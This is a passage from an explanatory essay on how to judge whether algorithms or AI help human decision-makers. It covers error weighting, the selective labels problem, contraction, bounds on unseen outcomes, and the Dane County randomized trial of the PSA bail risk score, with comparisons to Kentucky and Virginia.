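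Their newer meta-analysis covers generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. Humans with AI again did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of human alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects included a score for AI alone, so for most of this literature we cannot tell whether the human was helping. The pooled outcomes include speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, and the results vary so widely that the averages are of little use for predicting results at any particular hospital.

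In medicine, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared AI systems with physicians who had ordinary tools. In the study, 101 American physicians wrote treatment plans for cases that a generalist had referred to a specialist. For some cases they could use internet search and medical reference works but no AI, for others an AI chatbot, and for others any tool they liked. They wrote better plans with the chatbot than without AI, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out good recommendations that the chatbot made, and would have outscored it if they had added all of them to their own plans. An AI model graded the plans, which again raises the worry about shared mistakes, although it agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another.

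AI alone is the natural comparator if a hospital could let the software decide. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that humans alone are the more useful comparator where law, ethics or safety rules that out. But a tool can then pass by improving on unaided human decisions, even if the people using it are much less accurate than the tool alone.

### How much worse is a missed case?

Kelly and colleagues also compared the software with the first human to read each scan. The software flagged 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the reader, but it correctly cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the reader. At these rates, in a group with 2,001 cancers and 113,972 healthy women, the software misses about 209 fewer cancers and recalls about 1,025 more healthy women. If a missed cancer counts *w* times as much as a needless recall, the weighted error total is *w*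 × missed cancers + needless recalls.

| Weight of a missed cancer (*w*) | Total for software | Total for first reader | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,414 | 6,598 | First reader |
| 5 | 11,086 | 11,106 | Almost equal |
| 10 | 15,676 | 16,741 | Software |

The misclassification rate counts a missed cancer the same as a false alarm, a weight of 1, and by that measure the software makes more errors than the reader. Few people would weigh a missed cancer so lightly, and above a weight of about five the software does better. The true break-even weight is probably higher, because the software marked the wrong spot in some of the extra cancers it is credited with finding.

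The weight given to each type of error also changes whether AI appears to help the sleep specialists. With AI, the average specialist missed 12 disturbances instead of 23, but marked 90 false ones instead of 61. Their F1 score, which gives equal weight to the share of real events found and the share of marks that were right, stayed at 0.57. Their F2 score, which gives more weight to finding real events, rose from 0.63 to 0.70.

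Researchers have no agreed way to weight different errors against each other. Wu and colleagues counted a moderate error eight times as heavily as a mild one, and a severe error 24 times as heavily, because the ranking of AI systems changed little around those values. That stability does not show that patients would choose the same weights. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead reported the result of the Wisconsin bail trial over a range of weights.

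An average can hide differences between individuals. In the sleep study, the average gain from AI was zero, but some scorers improved and others got worse. The nine scorers' unaided F1 scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.70. The AI alone scored 0.51, better than three of them and worse than six. With AI, one of the weaker specialists rose from 0.48 to 0.56, while the best fell from 0.70 to 0.61. Another accepted nearly everything the AI suggested and found 75 of the 76 real events, but their false marks rose from 156 to 236. A clinic would therefore want to know which kinds of scorer it employs.

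### Is a flawed comparison better than none?

Backers can reply that hospitals have to decide now, and that an imperfect comparator is still better than none. Wu and colleagues, who ask "compared with what?", estimated that doing nothing could lead to severe harm in 37% of their cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems they tested. Even the best of those systems looks dangerous when judged against perfection, but a patient who cannot reach a specialist has no perfect alternative.

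The expert panel calculation partly supports the reply. If the panel errs independently, the benefit looks smaller, but the human with AI still comes out ahead, with an error rate of 14% against 18%. The reply is weaker when the flaw favours one side, as when the panel shares the software's mistakes or the clinicians lack the patient's history. Adding more cases does not remove that kind of error, and it makes the wrong answer look more certain.

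Doing nothing is a weak comparator, because the generalists who sent these cases to a specialist would otherwise have written their own plans. The randomized comparison with 101 generalists is therefore better evidence. Likewise, a rural clinic with one clinician and no specialist can reasonably rely on a study of single unaided clinicians, because that is the care its patients would otherwise get, but a British screening service cannot, because it uses second readers and arbitrators.

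## Cases whose outcome is never seen

Court files record false negatives, where a released defendant misses court, but not false positives, where a jailed defendant would have come back. Because of this selective labels problem, the files cannot show how often judges jail people needlessly.

The same gap affects any algorithm that researchers test on those files. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls finding it in the records of a company that made small loans. The records showed whether borrowers repaid loans that an officer had granted and the software would have refused, but they had no repayment data for applicants the officer had refused and the software would have accepted, because those loans were never made. Past records can show what happens when an algorithm is stricter than the people it would advise, but not when it is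 more lenient.

### Why released defendants are a poor test

Training and testing software only on released defendants gives misleading results when judges act on information missing from the data. Suppose 200 defendants have identical records. A judge notices that 100 of them have a relative in the courtroom who promises to drive them to the next hearing, so she releases those 100 and jails the rest. Ten of the released defendants miss court, and 40 of the jailed ones would have missed it if released.

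Software that has only the records estimates from the released group that people with this record miss court 10% of the time, and a test on other released defendants gives the same rate. But the true rate for all 200 people with this record is 25%, so a court that released them all on the software's advice would expect 20 missed hearings and get 50.

The software should estimate P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance of the outcome *Y* for a person with record *X*. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that it actually estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, released). They add that collecting more data does not always help, because judges never release some kinds of defendant. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so any prediction about how they would behave if released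 is a guess based on other kinds of people.

Judges can also jail people who would have stayed out of trouble. If software rates those people dangerous, those errors aren't counted, and its measured accuracy is too high. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) argues that this is a legal problem because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, yet a company could document its system's accuracy in full and still leave out the cases that matter most.

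### Contraction

In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a test that uses only observed outcomes. They called it contraction, because it starts with the people a lenient judge released and shrinks that group. In the example below, a defendant "fails" by missing court or getting arrested again.

1. A lenient judge released 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them failed.
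2. A stricter judge in the same court released 80 of 100, and 14 failed.
3. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk. The researchers strike off the 10 riskiest, as if the court had jailed them, which leaves 80 released, the same number as for the stricter judge.
4. The researchers look up what those 10 people did. Six had failed, so 12 failures remain among the 80.

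The stricter judge and the algorithm each jail ten more people than the lenient judge does. The stricter judge's extra jailings prevent four failures and the algorithm's prevent six. The researchers never have to guess an outcome, and the comparison holds even if the judges knew things that the data omit. If that knowledge made the algorithm's ranking wrong, the ten people it picked would have failed less often, and the test would show fewer failures prevented.

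The comparison is fair only if cases reach judges as if at random, for example because judges work in rotation. Otherwise the lenient judge may have had lower-risk defendants. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) expresses this condition by treating the judge's identity as an instrumental variable, an economics term for something that changes the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The comparison also needs many defendants per judge. With 100 each, a gap of two failures could easily be chance. At these failure rates, each judge would need about 2,300 defendants for a gap of two percentage points to reach twice its standard error.

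Contraction cannot test an algorithm that is more lenient than the most lenient judge. In the example, the ten people whom the lenient judge jailed stay in jail. The algorithm might have released some of them, and nobody knows what they would have done. The 12 failures therefore come from a mixed system in which a judge screens out ten people, perhaps using information not in the file, and the algorithm then screens out ten more.

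### The New York simulation

In 2018 Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and three colleagues published *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the best-known attempt to measure how much better an algorithm would do than judges. They used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, about three-quarters of whom judges had released. They trained a program on released defendants to predict who would miss court, based on the charge, criminal record and age, and tested it on cases not used in training. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants the program rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed court.

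Contraction suggested that stricter judges did not choose their extra detainees well. They drew them from the whole range of predicted risk instead of starting with those with the highest predicted risk.

The study's headline numbers come from a further simulation, in which the algorithm ranks all defendants by risk and the court jails the riskiest. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that this could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. A city could not have both in full. "Crime" here is a general label for the outcome, which in the main simulation is failing to appear in court.

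Unlike contraction, this simulation releases people whom judges had jailed, so it needs outcomes that were never observed. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated those outcomes from released defendants with similar records. The two main estimates therefore rest on weaker evidence than the finding about stricter judges.

Another objection is that judges may not have the same goal as the algorithm. A judge who releases a risky defendant because she has small children at home has made a mistake if the only aim is to prevent missed hearings, but perhaps not otherwise. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) makes the general point that accuracy may not be a court's only or most important goal. Kleinberg and colleagues partly answered this objection by finding that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. They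 could not check aims that the data don't record.

The law narrows the objection, because New York judges were supposed to consider only whether the person would return to court. It is harder to know whether they kept to that.

Press reports can make such findings sound stronger than they are. The MIT economist Ashesh Rambachan later analysed 758,027 New York bail decisions and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reported this as meaning that algorithms would be 20% more accurate than judges. But the estimate is a share of judges and doesn't measure how accurate an algorithm would be. The article also reports Rambachan's warning that automation might not be better, depending on what the justice system aims to achieve.

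### Filling in the missing outcomes

The New York simulation used a form of imputation, giving jailed defendants the outcomes of similar released ones. This works if the researchers have all the information the judge had. That assumption is unusually easy to defend in *Triage Score* (2026), for which Imai, Shin and colleagues ran a trial of the PSA in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first bail decision without a hearing, using the charges, a short sworn statement by the arresting officer and any criminal history they looked up. In a randomly chosen half of cases, they also saw the PSA. The researchers obtained all these materials and compared the officers' statements using an open language model's internal numerical representations of the text. The assumption is much harder to defend where judges also see the defendant and hear lawyers argue.

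When nearly all experts would treat a type of case the same way, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose recording the experts' prediction as the outcome. They tried this on data from a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate, using the first report about each of 47,305 children. It made little difference, partly because workers were seldom sure enough to dismiss a report. The researchers also used a version of the data with partly invented outcomes, in which they made the confident dismissals correct. Software trained only on investigated cases did badly on this version, but this showed only when the test included the dismissed cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if experts agree because they share a prejudice.

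Another approach also uses differences between judges, as contraction does, but extrapolates beyond the most lenient judge. Suppose one judge releases 80% of defendants with low risk scores, and 10% of those released commit misconduct. Another releases 90%, and 11% do. Extending the line to an imaginary judge who releases everyone gives 12%. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) used the near-random assignment of New York judges to correct for the missing outcomes, and the corrected algorithms predicted misconduct more accurately. The weak point is the extrapolation, because there are no judges in that range to check it against.

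### Worst cases and breakdown points

Instead of guessing the missing outcomes, researchers can calculate the best and worst results those outcomes would allow. For example, in 52.7% of the cases decided by Utah judges who did not see the PSA, the judge required cash bail although the PSA recommended release without it. Nobody knows how many of these people would have had a new arrest if released without cash bail. In another 5.0%, the judge released someone without cash bail against the PSA's recommendation, and 17.4% of these people had a new arrest within two years. In the remaining cases the judge and the PSA agreed, so their errors were the same.

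Let *q* be the unknown share of the first group who would have had a new arrest. Then, for every 100 cases, following the PSA would have produced

52.7 × (2*q* − 1) + 5.0 × (0.826 − 0.174)

more errors than the judges made. The table also shows the weighted result if releasing someone who then has a new arrest counts five times as much as demanding cash needlessly.

| Assumed value of *q* | Extra errors under the PSA, equal weights | Extra errors, new arrests count five times |
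|---|---|---|
| 0% (best case for the PSA) | −49 | −53 |
| 9.8% (same as people whom both would release) | −39 | −22 |
| 14.0% (same as this group had after cash bail) | −35 | −9 |
| 100% (worst case for the PSA) | +56 | +263 |

Without any assumption about *q*, the PSA could be far better than the judges or far worse. With equal weights, it makes more errors than they do only if *q* is above 47%. That seems unlikely, since 14.0% of these people had a new arrest after cash bail. That figure is not *q*, because some of them spent time in jail and bail may have changed how others behaved, but it is far below 47%. With new arrests counted five times, the break-even point falls to about 17%, and the missing outcomes could easily change whether the PSA or the judges make fewer errors.

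Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, offer a compromise between guessing one value for the unseen cases and allowing every value. Researchers set a limit on how far unseen cases might differ from seen cases with the same recorded characteristics, and the method gives the range of results consistent with that limit. They can also find the "breakdown" level, the difference at which a conclusion no longer holds, and judge whether a difference that large is plausible. In Utah, starting from the 9.8%, the conclusion that the PSA makes fewer errors breaks down when the unseen group is about 37 percentage points riskier, or only 7 points riskier if new arrests are counted five times.

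Rambachan and colleagues applied this to loan applications at a large Australian bank. Among the loans the bank had made, a credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how different the applicants who did not get loans would have to be for this gap to vanish. The method cannot measure how different they really are, so people who know how the bank decides have to judge that.

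Recent methods allow stronger conclusions from the same data. When a trial gives only some judges a risk score, judges with the score and judges without it release different people. D'Amour explains how Ben-Michael and colleagues combine the outcomes from both groups to limit the range of possible results for AI alone more tightly than a comparison with the most lenient group does. Liu and colleagues examine whether a court could replace its algorithm with one that is fairer and no less accurate. They measure fairness by how equally the algorithm treats two groups of people, which does not depend on the missing outcomes. Their method can sometimes find a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. They have not yet published an application to real cases.

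### Patients and targets

Medicine had this problem before anyone applied machine learning to bail. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks from heart tracings, traces it to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983 on verification bias, the distortion that arises when doctors mostly test people they already suspect are ill. In a hypothetical screening programme, 100 of 1,000 people have cancer. Readers flag 60 of the people with cancer and 90 healthy people, and everyone flagged has a biopsy. One in ten of the people not flagged has a biopsy for an unrelated reason.

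| | Everyone | People who had a biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, flagged | 60 | 60 |
| Cancer, not flagged | 40 | 4 |
| Healthy, flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 810 | 81 |
| Share of cancers flagged | 60% | 94% |
| Share of healthy people cleared | 90% | 47% |

Judging the readers only by biopsied patients gives the false impression that they find nearly every cancer but raise far too many false alarms. Counting each biopsy of an unflagged patient ten times corrects both errors, as long as the reason for the biopsy was unrelated to cancer. If people had those biopsies because they had found a lump, the correction would exaggerate how many cancers the readers missed.

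Later events reveal some misses, as when a patient sent home with an undetected heart attack comes back. Waiting does not help when the decision ends the patient's life. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) studies people in a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors expect no recovery and withdraw life support, the patient dies and the prediction appears to have been right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) scores software in the usual way when the outcome is certain, and otherwise uses experts' guesses of what would have happened. Those guesses are a reasonable stand-in, but they come from the same kind of judgment the software is supposed to improve.

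In war, as with biopsies, nobody learns about the people left alone. Attacking someone makes it possible to find out who they were, whereas jailing a defendant hides what the person would have done. At Barisha, for example, nobody would have asked who was in the vehicle if it had not been attacked. Investigators can therefore check software that would have advised against a past strike, if they can establish who was hit, which is often disputed. They cannot use past strikes to check software that proposes attacking people whom human observers had passed over.

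Contraction could work in principle. It would start with the cell that attacks most readily and remove the targets that the software rates as least certain. But commanders would have to assign targets to cells as if at random, and there would have to be a reliable finding on each person killed.

### A simulated algorithm and a judge who uses one

In the New York simulation the algorithm decides, but in real courts judges can overrule it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured what happens when they do in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation. They extrapolated from differences across judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had decided. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that lenient judges wouldn't look like poor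 predictors just because they released more people.

Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15% of the usual rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than at random. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, information the algorithm did not have, while the weaker judges put more weight on characteristics such as race. *Man and machine* (2026), a review, calls the evidence on better judges suggestive, because the study had only 62 judges, of whom about six beat the algorithm.

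Angelova and colleagues compared judges who saw the algorithm's score with the algorithm alone. They found that the judges gave up much of the possible gain, but this comparison does not show whether the judges decided better than they would have without a score.

Advice can also change decisions for reasons that have little to do with prediction. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks judges may expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the system recommended it. A simulation that replaces the judge leaves out this effect.

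How often judges follow advice does not measure how much the advice changes their decisions. *Man and machine* reports that judges with the PSA followed its recommendation 70% of the time in one study, but that figure includes cases where they would have made the same decision anyway. In Utah, judges who could not see the recommendation made the decision it called for in 42% of cases, and judges who could see it did so in 48%. Following the PSA in every case would have changed 58 of every 100 decisions made without it, while showing it to judges made about six more match it.

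## Judges with and without a risk score

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County in Wisconsin gave the PSA to the official deciding bail in a randomly chosen half of hearings and withheld it in the other half. The trial compares officials deciding alone with officials who had the score, which the New York simulation and the study of judges' overrides could not do. It also helps address the selective labels problem, because Ben-Michael and colleagues showed how to measure the change in errors even though one of the two kinds can't be observed.

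### The hearings and the coin flip

Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) describe first bail hearings in Dane County in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*. On weekday afternoons, people still in custody after an arrest appeared one at a time before a court commissioner, who made the first bail decision. Each hearing lasted three to seven minutes. A prosecutor described the charges and the person's record, and a public defender brought up anything favourable, such as a job or family in the county.

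The commissioner then chose between a signature bond, which let the person leave without paying, and cash bail, which the person had to deposit before leaving. Wisconsin's procedure for holding someone without bail was too burdensome to use, so a commissioner who wanted to keep someone in jail set a high cash bail. The choice did not fully determine who went home, because some people paid their cash bail and others with signature bonds stayed in jail for another reason, such as an immigration hold.

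County staff calculated the PSA scores from court and police databases. A second tool, the Decision Making Framework, turned the scores into a recommendation for either a signature bond or cash bail, plus a level of supervision. Each community that uses the PSA writes its own version of the framework. In the half of hearings with the score, the commissioner and both lawyers received a printout.

The coin flip mattered because the county was changing other things too. It had recently moved hearings forward, which cut the median wait from 64.5 hours to 47.7, and it began sending text reminders of court dates. A before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effects of these reforms with those of the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues list three such comparisons from other places, with conflicting results, in *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Two found that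 judges released more people without bail, with no change in missed hearings or new arrests. The third found that missed hearings fell from 30% to 24% and new arrests from 20% to 15%.

Besides random assignment, the comparison requires that the score affect the defendant's later behaviour only through the bail decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this condition single-blinding, meaning that the defendant does not know whether the commissioner has the score. A commissioner could break it by telling the defendant about the recommendation, if that changes how the defendant behaves. PBS Wisconsin reported a hearing where the commissioner described the case as close, ordered a signature bond and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

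A remark like that probably changes little. Supervision is a more serious problem. Commissioners could refer people to the county's pretrial office for supervision but seldom specified a level. According to Greiner and colleagues, the office then used the framework's recommended level for people in the score group and its own judgment for everyone else. Two people with the same signature bond could get different supervision because of the coin flip. If supervision affects behaviour, the score can affect the outcome through supervision as well as through the commissioner's decision.

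### Why the difference can be known when the error rates cannot

If the aim is to prevent new arrests, a false negative is a signature bond for someone who is then arrested again, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. Only the false negatives can be identified from the files, so neither group's misclassification rate can be known.

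But the coin flip makes the two groups alike, apart from chance. The share of people who would have no new arrest if given a signature bond, *S*, is therefore the same in both. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, which is a true negative (TN), or cash bail, which is a false positive (FP). Writing 0 for the group without the score and 1 for the group with it:

*S* = TN₀ + FP₀ = TN₁ + FP₁

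Rearranging gives

FP₁ − FP₀ = TN₀ − TN₁

Everything on the right is in the files. If the score group has ten fewer true negatives, it must have ten more false positives, because those ten people have to be somewhere. Adding the change in false negatives (FN) gives the change in total errors:

(FN₁ − FN₀) + (TN₀ − TN₁)

Here is a hypothetical trial with 1,000 people in each group.

| | Without the score | With the score | Change |
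|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 700 | 680 | −20 |
| Signature bond, new arrest (false negative) | 175 | 165 | −10 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest (true negative) | 525 | 515 | −10 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 320 | +20 |
| Needless cash bail (false positive) | unknown | unknown | +10 |
| Total errors | unknown | unknown | 0 |

False negatives fall by one percentage point and false positives rise by one, so the commissioners have become stricter, but their total errors stay the same. The next table shows that this holds for every value of *S*.

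| People per 1,000 who would have no new arrest on a signature bond | False positives without and with the score | Total errors without and with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75 and 85 | 250 and 250 |
| 700 | 175 and 185 | 350 and 350 |
| 800 | 275 and 285 | 450 and 450 |

The misclassification rate could be 25% or 45%, but it is the same for both groups in every row. If needless cash bail counts *v* times as much as a false negative, the weighted change in errors is −10 + 10*v*. The score helps if needless bail counts half as much as a false negative, and does harm if it counts twice as much.

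This method makes no assumption about why commissioners decided as they did, so it works even if they relied on things the researchers never saw. It needs large groups, though. With 1,000 people in each, chance alone would typically make *S* differ between them by about two points, so a real trial of this size could not detect one-point changes like these. The supervision problem also affects this method. If the framework's supervision levels kept ten more people per 1,000 out of trouble, the true rise in false positives would be 20, but the formula would give 10.

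### Decisions moved a little and errors did not

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. They used only first arrests, to limit the chance that a score given at an earlier hearing influenced a later one. About a quarter of the cases led to a new arrest. The commissioners went against the recommendation roughly 30% of the time. Having the score raised their agreement with the recommendation by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

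False negatives, false positives and the misclassification rate did not change significantly, either overall or among men, women, white or non-white defendants. There was also no significant evidence that commissioners overrode the recommendation in the right cases.

The finding of "no significant change" does not rule out a modest benefit. In the supplement, the standard error for the change in the misclassification rate is 3.6 points, so the 95% margin of error is about seven points either way. According to the supplement, a trial of 2,000 cases would have an 82% chance of detecting a ten-point change, but only a 30% chance of detecting a five-point change.

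The score could have reduced errors by little more than five percentage points. If seeing it never pushed a commissioner away from its recommendation, it changed about 5.6 decisions in every 100. If every change had corrected a mistake, errors would have fallen by 5.6 points, and the trial would probably have missed a reduction of that size. The interim data therefore rule out a large effect but could not have confirmed the largest likely one.

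The trial may also understate the benefit, because the same commissioners decided cases in both groups and may have learned to weigh a person's record as the PSA does, even when they had no printout.

### The score on its own

Judges made every decision in the Dane County trial, so it had no AI-alone group. Because of selective labels, Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range of possible results for the score alone, and they used data from both groups (judges with and without the score) to narrow that range.

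Suppose the score recommends a signature bond for 750 people in each group of 1,000. Commissioners without the score agree in 600 of these cases, and 130 of those people are arrested again while 470 are not. Commissioners with the score agree in 630 cases, and 125 people are arrested again while 505 are not. Because the groups are alike, at least 130 of the 750 would be arrested again if all 750 received signature bonds, and at least 505 would not. The outcomes of the other 115 are unknown, compared with 150 or 120 if the researchers had used only one group. Following the score would therefore produce between 130 and 245 false negatives among the 750.

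In the real data, the range was narrow enough to show that following the score would have led to more needless cash bail than the commissioners' decisions did. If false positives and false negatives count equally, the data do not show whether the commissioners or the score did better overall, although the score did worse for non-white defendants. The data show the commissioners doing better if a false positive counts at least 1.78 times as much as a false negative. They do not show the score alone doing better at any relative weight between 0.01 and 100.

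The supplement also tests giving everyone a signature bond, a rule that needs no information. This rule beats the commissioners once a false positive counts roughly twice as much as a false negative. Someone who weighs needless bail heavily enough to prefer the commissioners to the score is therefore close to preferring no cash bail at all.

The PSA looked harsh in Dane County partly because decisions there were already lenient. Of people arrested there between 2012 and 2016, 72% got only a signature bond while they waited for trial. In the Utah trial, when judges and the PSA disagreed, the judges were usually harsher, so following the PSA would have made decisions more lenient. How strict the PSA looks depends on the officials it is compared with and on the framework each place writes for using it.

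Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the same test on Llama 3, an open language model. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the facts that feed the PSA, and had it choose between cash bail and release. Llama 3 was also harsher than the commissioners and imposed unnecessary cash bail more often. It is far weaker than the best models of 2026, and it did not get the police account of the arrest or hear the lawyers, so its result is little evidence of what a current model could do with the full file.

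The method gives much less precise answers without randomization. The supplement applies it to records from Pennsylvania, where judges had decided without a risk score, to test whether the score or untrained online workers would have done better. In every comparison, the range of possible differences included zero.

### The final results

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) has since summarised results from the full trial, covering all 30 months of hearings with two years of follow-up. Commissioners who had the score moved modestly towards its recommendations. The table shows their decisions about people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest.

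| Decision for people who scored 5 | With the score | Without the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

New arrests occurred in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Missed hearings, new violent arrests, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly either. These outcomes test the claim about harm, while the interim analysis tested the claim about decisions. The summary does not give a misclassification rate for the full trial.

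Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA sorted people poorly by risk in Dane County, where missed hearings rose only slightly from the lowest scores to the highest. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it covers only people who spent time out of jail. If commissioners kept the riskiest high scorers in jail, the high scorers who got out would be less risky than high scorers in general.

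The other explanation is that bail itself had little effect. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not under a condition such as low cash bail. If the score changes six decisions in 100 and doesn't happen to pick out the people who respond to bail, at most about three people in 1,000 would behave differently, which is too few for a trial of this size to detect.

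The 5% figure also affects what counts as an error. Ben-Michael and colleagues judge cash bail only by what the person would have done on a signature bond, but acknowledge that the right decision may also depend on what the person would have done with cash bail. If cash bail changes the behaviour of so few people, most of the cash bail decisions counted as correct made no difference to what the person did.

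A Dane County memo, Clark-Bernhardt's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019), announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. This change ended the comparison group four years before the final results.

### Kentucky and Virginia

Judges' decisions have sometimes changed much more than they did in Dane County. The supplement describes the Manhattan Bail Project of the early 1960s as the first randomized trial in the legal field. In that project, a simple risk tool combined with phone reminders raised the share of defendants released without bail from 14% to 60%, with no significant change in missed hearings. Because the two measures were introduced together, the tool's separate effect is unknown.

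Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in 2011. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points afterward, according to The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that her study also found a longer-term rise in missed hearings and no meaningful change in new arrests.

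Albright's study of reputational cover used the same reform and helps explain why decisions changed. Kentucky judges already saw each defendant's predicted risk before June 2011. The reform added a recommendation against money bail for everyone below a cut-off, and Albright compared the change in decisions below the cut-off with the change above it. In the March 2024 version of the study, the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about half. Better prediction cannot explain the change, because the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less, which widened the gap between Black and white defendants with the same score.

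Virginia used risk scores in felony sentencing with the aim of shrinking its prison population (notice of a talk by Stevenson, in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote*, 2021). Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but that this brought no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. An abstract of the 2019 version reports that sentences grew longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones, that there was no robust evidence of less reoffending, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

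Neither state randomized its hearings or trials, so other changes in the same years could account for part of these results. But as in Dane County, the main finding was that judges responded to the scores without clearly making the public safer.

### Judges who override the score

Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests that they had aims other than preventing new crimes. These departures, like those of the New York judges, are not necessarily mistakes.

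Judges also differ in whether they want a score at all. *Judging Risk* found that judges' use of risk assessment in sentencing varied widely and that surveyed judges were divided over it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) suggests that a score that misrepresents someone's risk can undermine the legitimacy of the judge who relies on it, which is one reason for caution.

Newer studies examine what would happen if judges overrode the algorithm less often. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges in one large city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) compared judges who follow recommendations at different rates. They found that the judges who follow recommendations least could release more people and narrow racial disparities,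 without affecting public safety, by following them more often.

Both studies compare judges who already have a recommendation, so they cannot show whether having one helps. The finding about releases also does not apply to Dane County, where following the recommendation more often would have meant more cash bail.

### Would a better score or better training change the answer?

Supporters of risk scores can reply that Dane County tested a weak tool. The PSA is meant to work anywhere in the United States. The University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* reports that the PSA's developers used about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, and that researchers have since validated it on more than half a million. If it still sorted people poorly by risk in Dane County, a score built on local data might do better.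 The interim trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit.

Part of this reply is easy to test. Ben-Michael and colleagues have published their data, and their method can estimate a range of results for any rule applied to the trial's cases, as it did for Llama 3. Anyone with a better score can calculate what it would have recommended and check whether it beats the commissioners. A new trial would still be needed to learn how commissioners would use the score.

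A better score would face two limits in Dane County. Commissioners changed only a few decisions after seeing the PSA, though they might follow a tool they trusted more. If bail changes the behaviour of only 5% of people, even perfectly predicting who will be arrested again would prevent few arrests. A better score could still spare people needless cash bail. The 5% estimate comes from one county, and a score might achieve more where judges jail more people outright.

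The case for training is weaker. Training could slow the return to old habits that Stevenson saw in Kentucky, but someone has to decide what to train judges to do. Teaching them to follow the score would have made judges in Dane County harsher, and it would remove the good overrides made by the few judges who beat the algorithm in Angelova and colleagues' study. Teaching them to override well would require feedback on their mistakes, which judges seldom get. More practice with the score will not make judges follow it if they depart from it because they have other aims.

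Danser and colleagues are running randomized studies of the PSA in other places, and plan to check whether the same two explanations hold there.

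## Clinicians with and without AI

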